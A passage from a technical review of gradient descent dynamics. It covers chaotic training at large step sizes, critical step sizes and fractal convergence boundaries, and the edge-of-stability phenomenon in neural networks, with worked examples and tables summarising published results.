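which has two wells, with minima at 1 and −1, and a crest at 0. The curvature at each minimum is 2, so both become unstable at η = 1. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, use this loss as a toy example and find positive Lyapunov exponents at large step sizes. Hofmann gives the thresholds, which mostly come from classical work on cubic maps.

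| Step size η | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.83 | Converges to a minimum, with the loss falling at every step |
| 0.83 to 1 | Converges, but the loss may rise on the way |
| 1 to 1.236 | Alternates between two points in one well |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | Cycles of period 4, 8, 16 and so on |
| 1.302 to 2 | Chaos, interrupted by ranges with stable cycles; runs can cross between wells above 1.598 |
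| Above 2 | Almost every run diverges |

At η = 1.1, for example, a run in the right-hand well ends up alternating between 1.116 and 0.815. The curvature at these points is 2.74 and 0.99, on either side of the threshold of 1.82. A step from the sharper point multiplies a small perturbation by −2.01, and a step from the flatter point multiplies it by −0.09. Each two-step cycle therefore shrinks the perturbation to 0.18 of its size, even though neither minimum is stable.

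In the chaotic range, small differences grow on average. The case η = 2 can be solved exactly. If we write w = √2 cos θ, each step triples the angle θ, apart from a change of sign, so the Lyapunov exponent is log 3, about 1.1, for almost every starting point. A difference of one billionth grows to the size of the whole region in about 20 steps.

The double well also describes what happens in the two-parameter problem when η is between 1 and 2. Hofmann finds that bounded runs approach the diagonal, where they follow the cycles or chaos in the table. This attraction can be proved for the cycle of period 2. At η = 1.1, for example, each cycle shrinks a perturbation off the diagonal to 0.8 of its size. The evidence for attraction in the chaotic range is numerical.

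Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *From Stability to Chaos*, proved a similar sequence of phases for other models, including two-layer networks with quadratic activations and orthogonal training data. Kong and Tao (2020), in *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, had already found chaos in losses with fine ripples on top of a broad shape. Gradient descent can behave chaotically there if the steps are too long for the ripples but short enough for the broad shape. Its position then follows a probability distribution instead of settling at a point, although the algorithm uses no randomness.

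### The exact critical step size

For η|y| below 1, some minimisers are stable, but a run still has to reach one. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, worked out exactly when it does. Their result also covers the case where u and v are vectors and uv is their inner product. Let S be the sum of the squares of all the parameters at the start. The critical step size is the smaller of

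1/|y| and 8/(S + √(S² − 16y(uv − y))).

From almost every starting point, gradient descent converges to a minimiser if η is below this value and doesn't if η is above it. For y = 1, the table compares this critical value with 2 divided by the sharpness at the starting point.

| Start | 2 / sharpness at the start | Critical step size |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 2.02 | 1 |
| (5, 0.201) | 0.080 | 0.160 |
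| (3, 3) | 0.077 | 0.25 |
| (3, −3) | 0.071 | 0.20 |

For a start near the saddle, the initial sharpness gives too large a step-size limit, because the curvature rises on the way to the minimisers. In the other rows, it gives too small a limit. For a start very close to a minimiser with sharpness λ, the second expression is almost exactly 4/λ, which matches the limit that Lewkowycz and colleagues found for two-layer linear networks.

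For a fixed step size, the starts that converge fill an ellipse in the plane of u and v, apart from a set of zero area. Near its edge, the outcome is extremely sensitive to the start. Take y = 1, η = 0.5 and three starts:

- From (2.72, 0), gradient descent converges to about (−0.57, −1.75).
- From (2.73, 0), it converges to about (−1.24, −0.81).
- From (2.74, 0), it diverges.

Liang and Montúfar prove that every disc around a point on the edge, however small, contains starts that lead to minimisers of arbitrarily large norm and others that lead to the saddle. Minimisers with sharpness above 2/η are unstable, so a run can end at one only by landing on it exactly, which has probability zero from a random start. Random starts are still unpredictable, because for any range of sharpness between 2|y| and 2/η, every such disc contains a region of positive area from which runs end in that range.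 Near the edge, large steps therefore no longer reliably favour flat or balanced minimisers.

The proof applies to every step size with η|y| below 1, but the edge moves outwards as the step size shrinks. Its distance from the origin is roughly 2/√η, or about 20 for y = 1 and η = 0.01. A run that starts near the origin with small steps is therefore far from the edge, and only the saddle can separate it widely from runs that start nearby.

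### How the update folds the parameter space

A run that starts exactly on the edge stays on it. Let z = η(uv − y) be its scaled error, which lies between −2 and 2. Each step changes z to

z³ − 3z.

As z goes from −2 to −1, the new value covers the whole range from −2 to 2. It covers the range again, in reverse, as z goes from −1 to 1, and a third time as z goes from 1 to 2. The update acts like stretching a strip to three times its length and folding it into a Z. Stretching separates neighbouring points, and folding keeps them in this range, where the next step can stretch them again.

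Folding also explains how nearby starts can reach such different minimisers. Each point on the edge has three values of z that lead to it in one step, nine that lead to it in two, and so on. These earlier points soon spread over the entire edge. So for any edge point and any destination, some start close to that point leads to that destination. A run that starts just inside the edge follows the chaotic motion for a while, then moves inwards and converges, so a small perturbation to it doesn't grow forever. The closer the start is to the edge, the longer the growth can last.

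Liang and Montúfar measure this complexity with *topological entropy*. For a given small distance, we count the largest possible set of N-step runs in which every two runs are further apart than that distance at some step. The entropy is the exponential rate at which this count grows with N, in the limit as the distance shrinks to zero. On a bounded region, a non-expansive update has zero entropy, because runs that start within a given distance of each other stay within it. For the product of two numbers, the entropy is at least log 3, so the count grows at least roughly like 3ᴺ. This bound comes from the edge of the ellipse alone. It shows that chaotic runs exist, but most runs inside the ellipse still converge.

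### Regularisation makes the edge fractal

Weight decay, which adds (α/2)(u² + v²) to the loss, removes the curve of minimisers. If α is below y, the new loss has only two minimisers, (s, s) and (−s, −s), where s = √(y − α). Liang and Montúfar prove that, near the edge of the region of convergence, it can still be unpredictable which of the two gradient descent reaches.

Each step multiplies u + v by 1 − η(r + α). If the steps are small, this factor is positive, so u + v keeps its sign and the run ends at the nearer minimiser. A long step can make the factor negative, and after an odd number of sign changes the run ends at the farther minimiser. Let Q be the denominator in the formula for the critical step size. For moderate α, almost every run converges if η is below 8/(4α + Q), and it converges to the nearer minimiser if η is below half that value.

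Weight decay also makes it hard to predict whether gradient descent converges. The edge is a smooth ellipse without weight decay, but becomes *fractal* with it, meaning that it has fine structure at every scale. In coordinates that remove the problem's symmetries, the fractal edge consists of three smaller, distorted copies of itself. Liang and Montúfar estimated its dimension as 1.249 for y = 0.5 and α = 0.2, compared with 1 for a smooth curve.

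The case y = 0 shows where the structure comes from. At (u, 0) the product is already correct, so only weight decay acts, and it moves the parameters straight towards the origin from any distance. The region of convergence therefore has spikes that extend to infinity along the axes, becoming exponentially thin. Folding copies these spikes all along the edge at smaller and smaller scales.

The dimension of the boundary determines how much it helps to know the starting point more precisely. If we know the starting point only to within a small error, the fraction of starting points whose outcome we predict wrongly typically scales as that error to the power 2 − 1.249, or about 0.75. Knowing the starting point ten times more precisely therefore cuts the number of wrong predictions to about a sixth, compared with a tenth if the boundary were smooth.

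### Matrices and ReLU networks

Replacing u, v and y with matrices gives *matrix factorisation*. Liang and Montúfar show that, for certain starting points, including multiples of the identity matrix, the problem splits into independent products, one for each singular value of the target. Each product follows the scalar theory with its own singular value as y. With singular values 4 and 1 and η = 0.3, the product for 4 cannot converge, because 0.3 × 4 is above 1, while the product for 1 can. They have no proof for other starting points, but their experiments show similar sensitivity, including in products of more than two matrices.

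They also trained a three-layer ReLU network to distinguish two classes of images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They used full-batch gradient descent from the same starting point each time and varied only the step size. Up to a certain step size, the final sharpness followed a smooth curve close to 2/η. Beyond it, tiny changes in η produced final values almost anywhere below 2/η. This resembles the spread of outcomes near the edge of the ellipse, although here the perturbation is to the step size instead of the starting point. They saw the same two regimes with cross-entropy loss and with momentum.

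In another experiment, they trained the network with weight decay from a grid of starting points on a two-dimensional slice through its parameter space. The points that led to a low loss, to a poor solution or to divergence formed fractal-looking patterns. Similar patterns appeared without weight decay, so the clean contrast between a smooth and a fractal edge doesn't seem to carry over to networks. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports a related pattern for a small tanh network whose two layers have separate step sizes. The border between the step sizes at which the network trains and those at which training diverges is still jagged at 25 times magnification.

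Much less has been proved for networks than for the scalar case. Liang and Montúfar prove that, at almost every step size, the update can fold the parameter space of networks with polynomial activations. They don't prove that it folds a region back over itself, which is what produces chaos in the scalar case, and their result doesn't cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial. The images show sensitivity down to the spacing of the grid, but they can't establish a fractal at every scale. The evidence for chaos in ReLU networks is therefore experimental, and it concerns step sizes near the limit beyond which training fails.

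## Neural networks on CIFAR-10: sharpness rises to the bound and stays there

Neural networks also reach curvatures of 2/η and above at ordinary step sizes, far below those at which training fails. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues tracked the sharpness throughout full-batch training and found that it usually rose to 2/η and then stayed there while the loss kept falling.

Their main example is a small image classifier with about 657,000 parameters. It takes a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers, passes them through two hidden layers of 200 units each, and outputs a score for each of ten classes. The hidden units apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, so the loss has a Hessian everywhere. The training set is the first 5,000 images of CIFAR-10.

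Cohen and colleagues trained this network with two losses. One was squared error, with a target score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The other was cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to more than two classes.

### Progressive sharpening

With η = 2/600, the stability threshold is 600, and the sharpness stays below it for the whole run. When the loss is squared error, the sharpness dips briefly and then climbs until the network classifies 99% of the training images correctly. Cohen and colleagues call this climb *progressive sharpening*.

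To measure how far the sharpness would rise without instability, they traced gradient flow with the Runge–Kutta method, which takes very small steps where the curvature is high. On a VGG network, a common type of image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.38 to 2,227.6, a factor of about 350.

The rise is larger for deeper networks, narrower networks and bigger training sets. It also depends on the task. When a network with one hidden layer learned to fit 20 points on a polynomial curve, the sharpness grew by a factor of 1.2 for a polynomial of degree 3, 3.2 for degree 4 and 63.5 for degree 5. Cohen and colleagues did not know why progressive sharpening happens, but they did find which part of the Hessian grows. For a single output z with target y and squared error, the Hessian of one example's loss is

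∇z∇zᵀ + (z − y)∇²z.

The first term depends on how sensitive the output is to the parameters, and its curvature is never negative. It usually accounts for most of the sharpness, and it grows during training. It also grows in the previous section's example, the product z = uv, where its curvature u² + v² rises from 0.02 to 2 as a run with small steps moves (u, v) from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1).

With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually falls again near the end of training. For two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss. Its second derivative with respect to the network's output multiplies the first term and shrinks as the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, so the sharpness drops even though the outputs keep getting more sensitive to the parameters.

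### Reaching the bound

At η = 0.01 the threshold is 200. Cohen and colleagues paused a run when its sharpness reached that value and recorded the top eigenvector of the Hessian, then resumed training and tracked the run's position along this eigenvector.

The position swung from side to side, with each swing larger than the last, as on a quadratic with curvature above 2/η. At first the swings were too small to noticeably affect the loss, which kept falling smoothly. After about 215 steps they were large enough to make the loss spike. The loss then came back down and continued to fall unevenly over the rest of the 1,000 steps shown, whereas on a quadratic the run would have diverged.

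This can happen when the sharpness is only slightly above the threshold. If the sharpness stayed at 205, each step would multiply a perturbation along the top eigenvector by −1.05, and 215 steps would magnify it about 36,000 times.

Cohen and colleagues also tested how well a quadratic approximates the loss near the current parameters. At several points in training, they replaced the loss with the quadratic that has the same value, gradient and Hessian at those parameters, and continued gradient descent on it. Before the sharpness reached 2/η, the loss on the quadratic closely matched the loss on the real network. Afterwards, gradient descent on the quadratic quickly diverged, while the real network kept learning. Something other than the local gradient and Hessian must therefore limit the swings, and the next section explains what it is.

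They named this regime the *edge of stability*. They found it in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with both losses, and also in larger image classifiers and a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text. The sharpness settles just above 2/η with squared error and somewhat higher with cross-entropy. With momentum, it settles at or oscillates around the corresponding threshold.

In the tanh network, each of the six largest Hessian eigenvalues rose and then levelled off, though with cross-entropy some levelled off below 2/η. A perturbation can therefore persist or grow in several directions at once.

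Other researchers had already seen parts of this pattern. In 2018, Lei Wu, Chao Ma and Weinan E noticed that full-batch runs ended with a sharpness of about 2/η, although stability only requires it to be no higher. That same year, Chen Xing and co-authors observed that full-batch gradient descent bounces between the walls of a valley while the loss goes up and down. In 2019, Stanisław Jastrzębski and co-authors found that the sharpness first rises in minibatch training too, and that it peaks at a lower value when steps are larger or batches smaller. In 2020, they made assumptions that together predict the edge of stability for full-batch training, but they ran no full-batch experiments.

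### Curvature that adjusts to the step size

In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained the tanh network with η = 2/200 until it reached the edge of stability, then cut the step size to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness began to climb immediately and stopped when it reached the new threshold of 300.

Right after the cut, each step multiplies a perturbation along the top eigenvector by 1 − 200 × 2/300, or about −0.33, so the perturbation shrinks quickly. Once the sharpness reaches 300, the factor is −1 again, so the smaller step size makes perturbations in that direction shrink only temporarily.

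In the convex guarantee, L is a fixed property of the loss, and we choose η to be at most 2/L. In these networks, the curvature depends on η, because training raises the sharpness until it reaches 2/η.

A step size can be small enough to stay below the bound throughout training, but it then takes longer. With cross-entropy, the tanh network needed 3,700 steps at such a step size and 1,000 at a larger one. The difference is much greater for standard image classifiers trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The table compares how many steps they need to reach the same training accuracy.

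| Network and training accuracy | Sharpness at the start | Highest sharpness on gradient flow | Steps needed below the bound | Steps needed with a larger η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with batch normalisation, 99% | 6.38 | 2,227.6 | At least 16,622 | 329 (η = 0.16) |
| VGG without it, 37.1% | 0.64 | 2,461.8 | At least 9,876 | 355 (η = 0.16) |
| ResNet, 43.2% | 1.07 | 760.6 | At least 26,923 | 99 (η = 2) |

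*Batch normalisation* rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and spread over a batch of examples. The last two rows cover only part of training, because tracing gradient flow to the end would have taken too much computation.

Adjusting the step size continually can also keep it below the bound. Cohen and colleagues tried setting it to 1/λ at every step, where λ is the current sharpness. On the tanh network, training was slower than with a step size fixed at 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the fixed step size soon made training unstable.

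### When runs separate

Cohen and colleagues compared runs that started at the same point with different step sizes, but did not perturb the starting point. They measured each run's distance from gradient flow at the same time t, which a run with step size η reaches after t/η steps. For the tanh network, this distance stayed almost zero until the sharpness reached 2/η, then began to grow right afterwards.

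Each finite step introduces a small error relative to gradient flow, so the early agreement between the two paths shows that these errors did not build up noticeably while the sharpness was below the threshold. The later separation is harder to interpret. Instability magnifies small differences, but gradient flow also continues into sharper regions where a run at the edge of stability can't stay, so the two paths would separate even if neither magnified small errors.

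The pattern isn't universal either. In some ReLU networks, and in the transformer, the distance grew from the start of training.

### Two ways to break the convex guarantee

The proof for convex losses requires every curvature to lie between 0 and 2/η. At the edge of stability, the largest curvature is at or above 2/η, so a step can flip a perturbation's sign and leave it the same size or larger.

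Neural networks also have negative curvature, which violates the lower limit. This curvature comes from the term (z − y)∇²z, which can add positive or negative curvature as long as the network makes errors. The run at η = 2/600 stayed below the upper limit at every step, but that doesn't show that perturbations to it couldn't grow. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports negative Hessian eigenvalues in large-scale training too, across several set-ups.

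Even weak negative curvature can matter if it lasts. Theories of the edge of stability often assume that the most negative curvature is small compared with the sharpness. If its size is 1% of 2/η, each step multiplies a perturbation along that direction by 1.02, and 1,000 steps would magnify it about 400 million times if the direction stayed the same. How long such directions usually last is unknown, and it can't be inferred from the sharpness, which is only the largest eigenvalue.

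### Minibatch training

In minibatch training, the full-batch sharpness usually settles below 2/η. Cohen and colleagues found that it still reached this threshold with large batches, but stayed lower as the batches got smaller. With cross-entropy loss and batches of eight images, the sharpness fell during most of training.

They also found signs that training adapts to the batch size as well as the step size. In a run with η = 0.01 and batches of 32, they repeatedly calculated how much the next step would change the full training loss on average over all possible batches. This average change was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. It would have been consistently positive for a step with half the batch size or twice the step size, and consistently negative for a step with twice the batch size or half the step size.

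Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified a quantity that does settle at 2/η, which they call *Batch Sharpness*. It is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches.

Batch Sharpness can exceed the full-batch sharpness, as a small example shows. Suppose two training examples have losses 10a² and 10b², each with curvature 20 along its own axis. Their average, 5a² + 5b², has sharpness 10. With one example per batch, every gradient points along the axis where that batch has curvature 20, so Batch Sharpness is 20. At η = 0.1, a full-batch step would remove any perturbation, but a minibatch step only flips the sign of its a or b component, so the perturbation never shrinks under minibatch steps.

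Beneventano (2026) points out in *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple* that the loss fluctuates throughout minibatch training. An uneven loss is therefore not a reliable sign of instability here.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive how far below 2/η the full-batch sharpness should settle:

gap = ηβσ²/(4α).

Here σ² is the variance of the minibatch gradient along the top eigenvector, α measures how strongly gradient steps raise the sharpness, and β measures how strongly swings along the top eigenvector lower it. For small batches, σ² is inversely proportional to the batch size, so halving the batch doubles the gap if the other quantities stay the same. With the full batch there is no noise, so the gap is zero. The formula agreed with the gaps that Liao and colleagues measured in three types of network on CIFAR-10. Their proof assumes limited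 gradient noise, so it may not cover very small batches.

*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* tested ten optimisers on batches of 4,096 images, with step sizes from 10⁻⁷ upwards. Below the edge, the optimisers behaved almost identically once their step sizes were adjusted for the total weight each gives to a gradient over time. For example, heavy ball with β = 0.9 behaved like plain gradient descent with a step size ten times larger. At the edge, the sharpness was inversely proportional to the step size, with a constant of proportionality that depended on the optimiser.

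Progressive sharpening did not occur in every run. When the step size was large enough to put the edge below the initial sharpness, the sharpness fell to the edge. It also fell at the smallest step sizes, but those runs may have been too short to show the rise. At η = 10⁻⁷, a run's 200,000 steps cover only as much training time as two steps at η = 0.01.

### Adaptive and non-Euclidean methods

Many networks are trained with *adaptive* optimisers such as Adam, RMSProp and AdaGrad, which divide each parameter's gradient by a measure of the size of its past gradients. This amounts to rescaling the parameters, so the relevant curvature is the top eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian. In 2022 Cohen and different co-authors found that this rescaled sharpness also settles near a stability threshold.

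Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, extend the idea to methods that define the length of a step differently. *ℓ∞-descent* defines length as the largest change in any one parameter, so it moves all parameters by the same amount. *Spectral gradient descent*, which underlies the popular optimiser Muon, defines it as the largest spectral norm among the changes to the layers' weight matrices. The *generalised sharpness* is the largest value of dᵀHd over all steps d of length 1, using the method's definition of length.

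The loss (a + b)²/2 has ordinary sharpness 2. In ℓ∞-descent the step (1, 1) has length 1, so the generalised sharpness is 4. At η = 0.6, plain gradient descent multiplies a + b by −0.2 at each step and converges. ℓ∞-descent multiplies it by −1.4 and diverges, although the ordinary sharpness is below 2/η.

In experiments with fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks, the generalised sharpness rose to 2/η and then stayed close to it, sometimes slightly above. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the ordinary sharpness stayed well below 2/η for ℓ∞-descent and spectral gradient descent. For these two methods, Islamov and colleagues could only estimate the generalised sharpness, by searching from several random starting directions. The search can miss the maximum, so the true value may be higher.

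On a quadratic with only positive curvature, they prove that these methods converge if the generalised sharpness is below 2/η. Neighbouring runs can still move apart first. Suppose the loss is 10a² + b²/2, whose generalised sharpness for ℓ∞-descent is 21, and let η be 0.01, about a tenth of the largest stable value. Two runs start at (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001). The slope in a is 20, so both runs move every parameter by about 0.2. But their slopes in b have opposite signs, so they move in opposite directions along b, as they would on either side of the kink in |x|. After one step they are at b = −0.199 and b = 0.199, and the gap between them has grown 199-fold.

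### Where the predicted threshold is off

Predictions of where the sharpness will settle are more accurate for some optimisers than for others. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a tanh network with five hidden layers on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using full-batch versions of many optimisers. For each run they divided the sharpness by its predicted threshold, taking momentum and rescaling into account. They then took the median of this ratio between the first time it rose above 0.75 and the last time it fell below 0.75. The table gives the range of these medians for each optimiser over up to five step sizes.

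| Optimiser | Sharpness divided by predicted threshold |
|---|---|
| Heavy ball | 0.82 to 0.96 |
| Adam | 0.93 to 0.98 |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.90 to 1.62 |
| RMSProp | 1.35 to 1.65 |
| AdaGrad | 1.42 to 21.07 |

For plain gradient descent and AdaGrad, the ratio rose with the step size. AdaGrad's ratio was highest at η = 0.1, the largest step size tested. Lee and Lee mark the statistics for AdaGrad and RMSProp as sparse, so the factor of 21 is weaker evidence than the figures for plain gradient descent.

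They explain the discrepancies by noting that an optimiser's steps need not follow the sharpest direction. They propose instead a ratio based on the curvature along the step the optimiser takes. The ratio's median was close to 1 for AdaGrad at every step size tested, and close to or below 1 for the other optimisers.

This ratio is 1 when a step leaves the loss unchanged and above 1 when the step raises it. A value near 1 is little evidence of how perturbations grow, because they can point in directions other than that of the step. At 1.62 times the threshold, plain gradient descent multiplies a small perturbation along the top eigenvector by about −2.2 in one step, whatever the direction of the run's own step.

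## Why training does not diverge once the bound is crossed

The gradient and Hessian at a point give a quadratic approximation of the loss, which has the same curvature everywhere. The curvature of a real loss varies, and Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) showed in *Self-Stabilization* that this variation limits the swings along the top eigenvector. Large swings push the parameters towards flatter regions, where the swings shrink.

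### How overshooting lowers the sharpness

Suppose a run is at distance x from the floor of a narrow valley, measured along the top eigenvector u. If the sharpness is S, the loss there is about ½Sx² above the floor. The run can reduce this height by moving back towards the floor, or by moving along the valley to a place where S is smaller. The gradient has a term for each movement. The term for the second is ½x²∇S, where ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness. It depends on third derivatives of the loss, so a quadratic approximation leaves it out.

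Because the term contains x², it has the same sign on both walls of the valley. The swings from side to side cancel over two steps, but the pushes towards lower sharpness add up. Damian and colleagues describe a cycle of four stages:

1. Ordinary gradient steps raise the sharpness to 2/η.
2. Above 2/η, each step flips the sign of x and makes it larger.
3. Once x is large enough, the push towards flatter regions outweighs the rise, and the sharpness falls.
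4. Below 2/η, x shrinks. The push fades and the sharpness starts to rise again.

### A model with two variables

Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. The usual factor 1 − ηλ is then −(1 + ηy), so one step gives

x → −(1 + ηy)x.

The step also moves the parameters by −η∇L − ½ηx²∇S in the other directions, where L is the loss. Multiplying this movement by ∇S gives the change in sharpness:

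y → y + η(α − βx²/2), with α = −∇L · ∇S and β = ‖∇S‖².

Here α measures how strongly ordinary gradient steps raise the sharpness, and β how strongly the swings lower it. The two effects balance when y = 0 and x alternates between √(2α/β) and −√(2α/β), and the sharpness then stays at 2/η.

This example follows a cycle with η = 0.01, which gives a threshold of 200, and α = 100, which makes the sharpness rise by 1 per step when there are no swings. The table gives x as a multiple of its balance value because β only sets the scale of x. The run starts with the sharpness at the threshold and a small displacement.

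| Step | Size of x | Sharpness | Factor applied to x at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 200 | −1 |
| 12 | 0.19 | 212 | −1.12 |
| 24 | 1.19 | 221 | −1.21 |
| 31 | 3.06 | 195 | −0.95 |
| 37 | 0.72 | 170 | −0.70 |
| 50 | 0.016 | 182 | −0.82 |
| 69 | 0.0023 | 201 | −1.01 |

The sharpness peaks at step 24, just after x passes its balance value. But it takes several more steps to fall below 200, and x keeps growing until then. The loss is about x²/η above the valley floor, so its height above the floor at step 31 is roughly nine times what it would be at the balance point. Loss peaks like this one are the spikes that appear in training at the edge of stability.

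The cycle doesn't repeat exactly, because when the sharpness returns to 200, x is far smaller than at the start. The sharpness will therefore climb further next time before the swings can stop it. Damian and colleagues show that the cycles would repeat exactly if the steps were infinitely small. The model then becomes a pair of differential equations equivalent to the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe predator and prey populations. In that version, starting from the values in the table gives a peak of about 2.5 times the balance value, and starting 100 times closer to the valley floor raises it only to 4.1 times.

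### The constrained path under the swings

While the model cycles around its balance point, it makes no lasting progress along u or ∇S but keeps moving downhill in every other direction. Damian and colleagues therefore propose that gradient descent at the edge of stability follows *projected gradient descent*. Each step of projected gradient descent is an ordinary gradient step followed by a move to the nearest point where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the slope along u is zero. The loss falls steadily along this path, which explains why the real loss falls in the long run despite its spikes.

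They prove that the run stays close to this path, and that an extended version of the two-variable model predicts its loss and sharpness, under these conditions:

- Gradient steps keep pushing the sharpness up along the whole constrained path.
- Only one eigenvalue of the Hessian is near 2/η.
- A substantial part of the loss gradient points against ∇S, and ∇S is about as large as the third derivatives allow.
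- The third derivatives change slowly enough from place to place.
- Curvature and third derivatives have only mild effects in directions other than u. In particular, the most negative curvature is a small fraction of the sharpness.

The proof covers only a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α), during which x must not fall far below its balance value. A small loop around the balance point takes about 4.4/(η√α) steps, so the guarantee lasts for a time comparable to one cycle.

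The experiments cover much longer runs. Damian and colleagues trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a small transformer on sentences labelled by sentiment, all with squared error. The predictions matched the measured loss and sharpness closely. After a few cycles, x and y settled at the balance point. In some other experiments, especially with logistic loss, the third derivatives changed too quickly for this model, and the predictions required a more general version of it.

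Two runs may move apart even if both follow paths constrained to sharpness at most 2/η. Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points, but the set of parameters that satisfy this constraint isn't necessarily convex.

### Two nearby runs at the balance point

Damian and colleagues use the model to follow a single run. The model can also describe how the difference between two runs changes near the balance point, although the calculation below isn't in their paper.

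Let p be the difference along u, with the sign flip at each step removed, and q the difference along ∇S, both measured as distances in parameter space. To first order, one step gives

new p = p + cq,
new q = q − cp, with c = η√(2α).

Each step turns the difference through a small angle and multiplies its length by √(1 + c²). The eigenvalues of the step are 1 ± iη√(2α). With the numbers in the table, c is 0.14, so the difference grows by 1% per step and by a factor of about 1.6 over a small loop of 45 steps. If the sharpness rose by only 0.04 per step, the growth would be 0.04% per step, and doubling would take more than 1,700 steps.

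This growth occurs because the Hessian at the balance point narrowly fails both conditions of the convex guarantee. In the example, its curvatures in the model's two directions are 201 and −1. The growth is so weak that terms the model leaves out determine whether differences grow or shrink.

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, studies one of these terms in a two-parameter loss. The basic model assumes that the sharpness doesn't change along u, but Berthier lets it change, so one wall of the valley is more sharply curved than the other. The cycles shrink towards the balance point if the sharpness changes more than √2 times as fast along u as along the valley. If it changes more slowly, the cycles grow until they are too large for the analysis to apply.

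If the ratio is 2 in the running example, the sharpness at the balance point alternates between about 228 and 172. If we ignore the smaller exchange between p and q, a step at the higher sharpness multiplies a difference along u by −1.28 and a step at the lower multiplies it by −0.72, so the two steps together multiply it by 0.92. When we include the exchange, small differences shrink by about 1% per step instead of growing by 1%.

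A perturbation can therefore grow by a factor above one on every second step for the rest of training without that growth compounding. The same is true in the two-point cycles of the double well. Berthier notes that real networks consistently lose the energy of these cycles while only one eigenvalue is at the threshold, but does not say which property of their losses causes this.

Away from the balance point, larger loops take longer than small ones. The loop in the table took 69 steps, compared with 45 for a small loop. If two runs are on loops of slightly different size, the one on the larger loop therefore falls behind. With infinitely small steps, where each loop repeats exactly, the gap between the runs grows roughly in proportion to time, not exponentially, and can't exceed the size of the loops.

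### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, leave out the details of the oscillations and model only the average path. Averaged over the swings, x is zero but x² is not, so the push towards lower sharpness remains. If σ² is the average of x², the path w(t) follows

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

They choose σ² to hold the sharpness at exactly 2/η whenever gradient flow would raise it further. This gives σ² = 2α/β, the square of the balance value in the two-variable model. The resulting flow, which they call a *central flow*, follows the negative gradient after removing the part that would raise the sharpness. Below the threshold, it reduces to gradient flow.

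The method also works when several eigenvalues are at the threshold. A matrix then replaces σ² and describes how strongly the run swings in each direction and how the swings are correlated. Three conditions determine this matrix: no eigenvalue may rise above 2/η, the swings must lie in the directions at the threshold, and the matrix must be a valid covariance matrix.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues derive the central flow by an informal argument and test it on several kinds of network. In one test they trained a vision transformer, an image classifier, with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached the bound of 2/η = 200 around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached it around step 3,600. The run stayed close to the central flow throughout, but kept moving further from ordinary gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the average size of the swings. It was less accurate at larger step sizes,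 after large loss spikes, and with cross-entropy rather than squared error.

The flow omits the individual swings, so it differs slightly from the real run at every step, yet in these results the two paths stay close. This is indirect evidence that training does not strongly magnify all small differences. But it gives little evidence about whether training magnifies differences in the swings themselves. Cohen, Damian and colleagues call the dynamics with one unstable direction "highly sensitive to initial conditions" and those with several "often chaotic", whereas Damian and colleagues call the regime "far from being chaotic". Experiments with pairs of runs address this disagreement more directly.

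Berthier has since given a more systematic derivation. It assumes a loss g + εh, where g forms a valley and εh adds a gentle slope along it. As ε shrinks, the motion separates into three timescales. The iterates swing across the valley at every step, the sharpness rises and falls over a time proportional to 1/√ε, and the iterates move along the valley over a time proportional to 1/ε. In the limit, the motion along the valley follows the central flow. Berthier derives this by matching terms of the same size, without bounding the error, and describes the results as conjectures with strong support. The results also assume that the valley is straight and that the sharpness along the average path stays at or below the threshold.

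That last assumption can fail if a run gets too close to the valley floor. In one of Berthier's examples, nothing pushes the run sideways, so x becomes exponentially small while the sharpness is below 2/η. The sharpness then climbs far past 2/η before the swings are large enough to lower it. By then, their push is so strong that the run diverges. Berthier conjectures that the central flow holds only if something disturbs the run sideways, such as a slight slope across the valley, noise or rounding error. Small perturbations would then help keep training stable by starting the swings early.

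Berthier finds that there is usually no balance point when several eigenvalues are at the threshold. For example, two unstable directions have two amplitudes of oscillation, but three numbers describe the curvature in their plane. Two fixed amplitudes generally can't keep all three constant, so the amplitudes must keep changing and only their averages can balance. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the fluctuations in sharpness shrank while one eigenvalue was at the threshold, then grew when a second reached it, and persisted. The calculation for two nearby runs at a balance point therefore applies only before the second eigenvalue reaches the threshold.

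Other continuous models keep the cycles that the central flow averages out. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) is designed for the later phase, when the swings have become regular, and *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) also reproduces the early loss spikes. In Berthier's comparison, these models produce the right kind of cycle but often get its size or timing wrong, so they match the training run only slightly better than the central flow does.

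### When a two-step cycle catches the run

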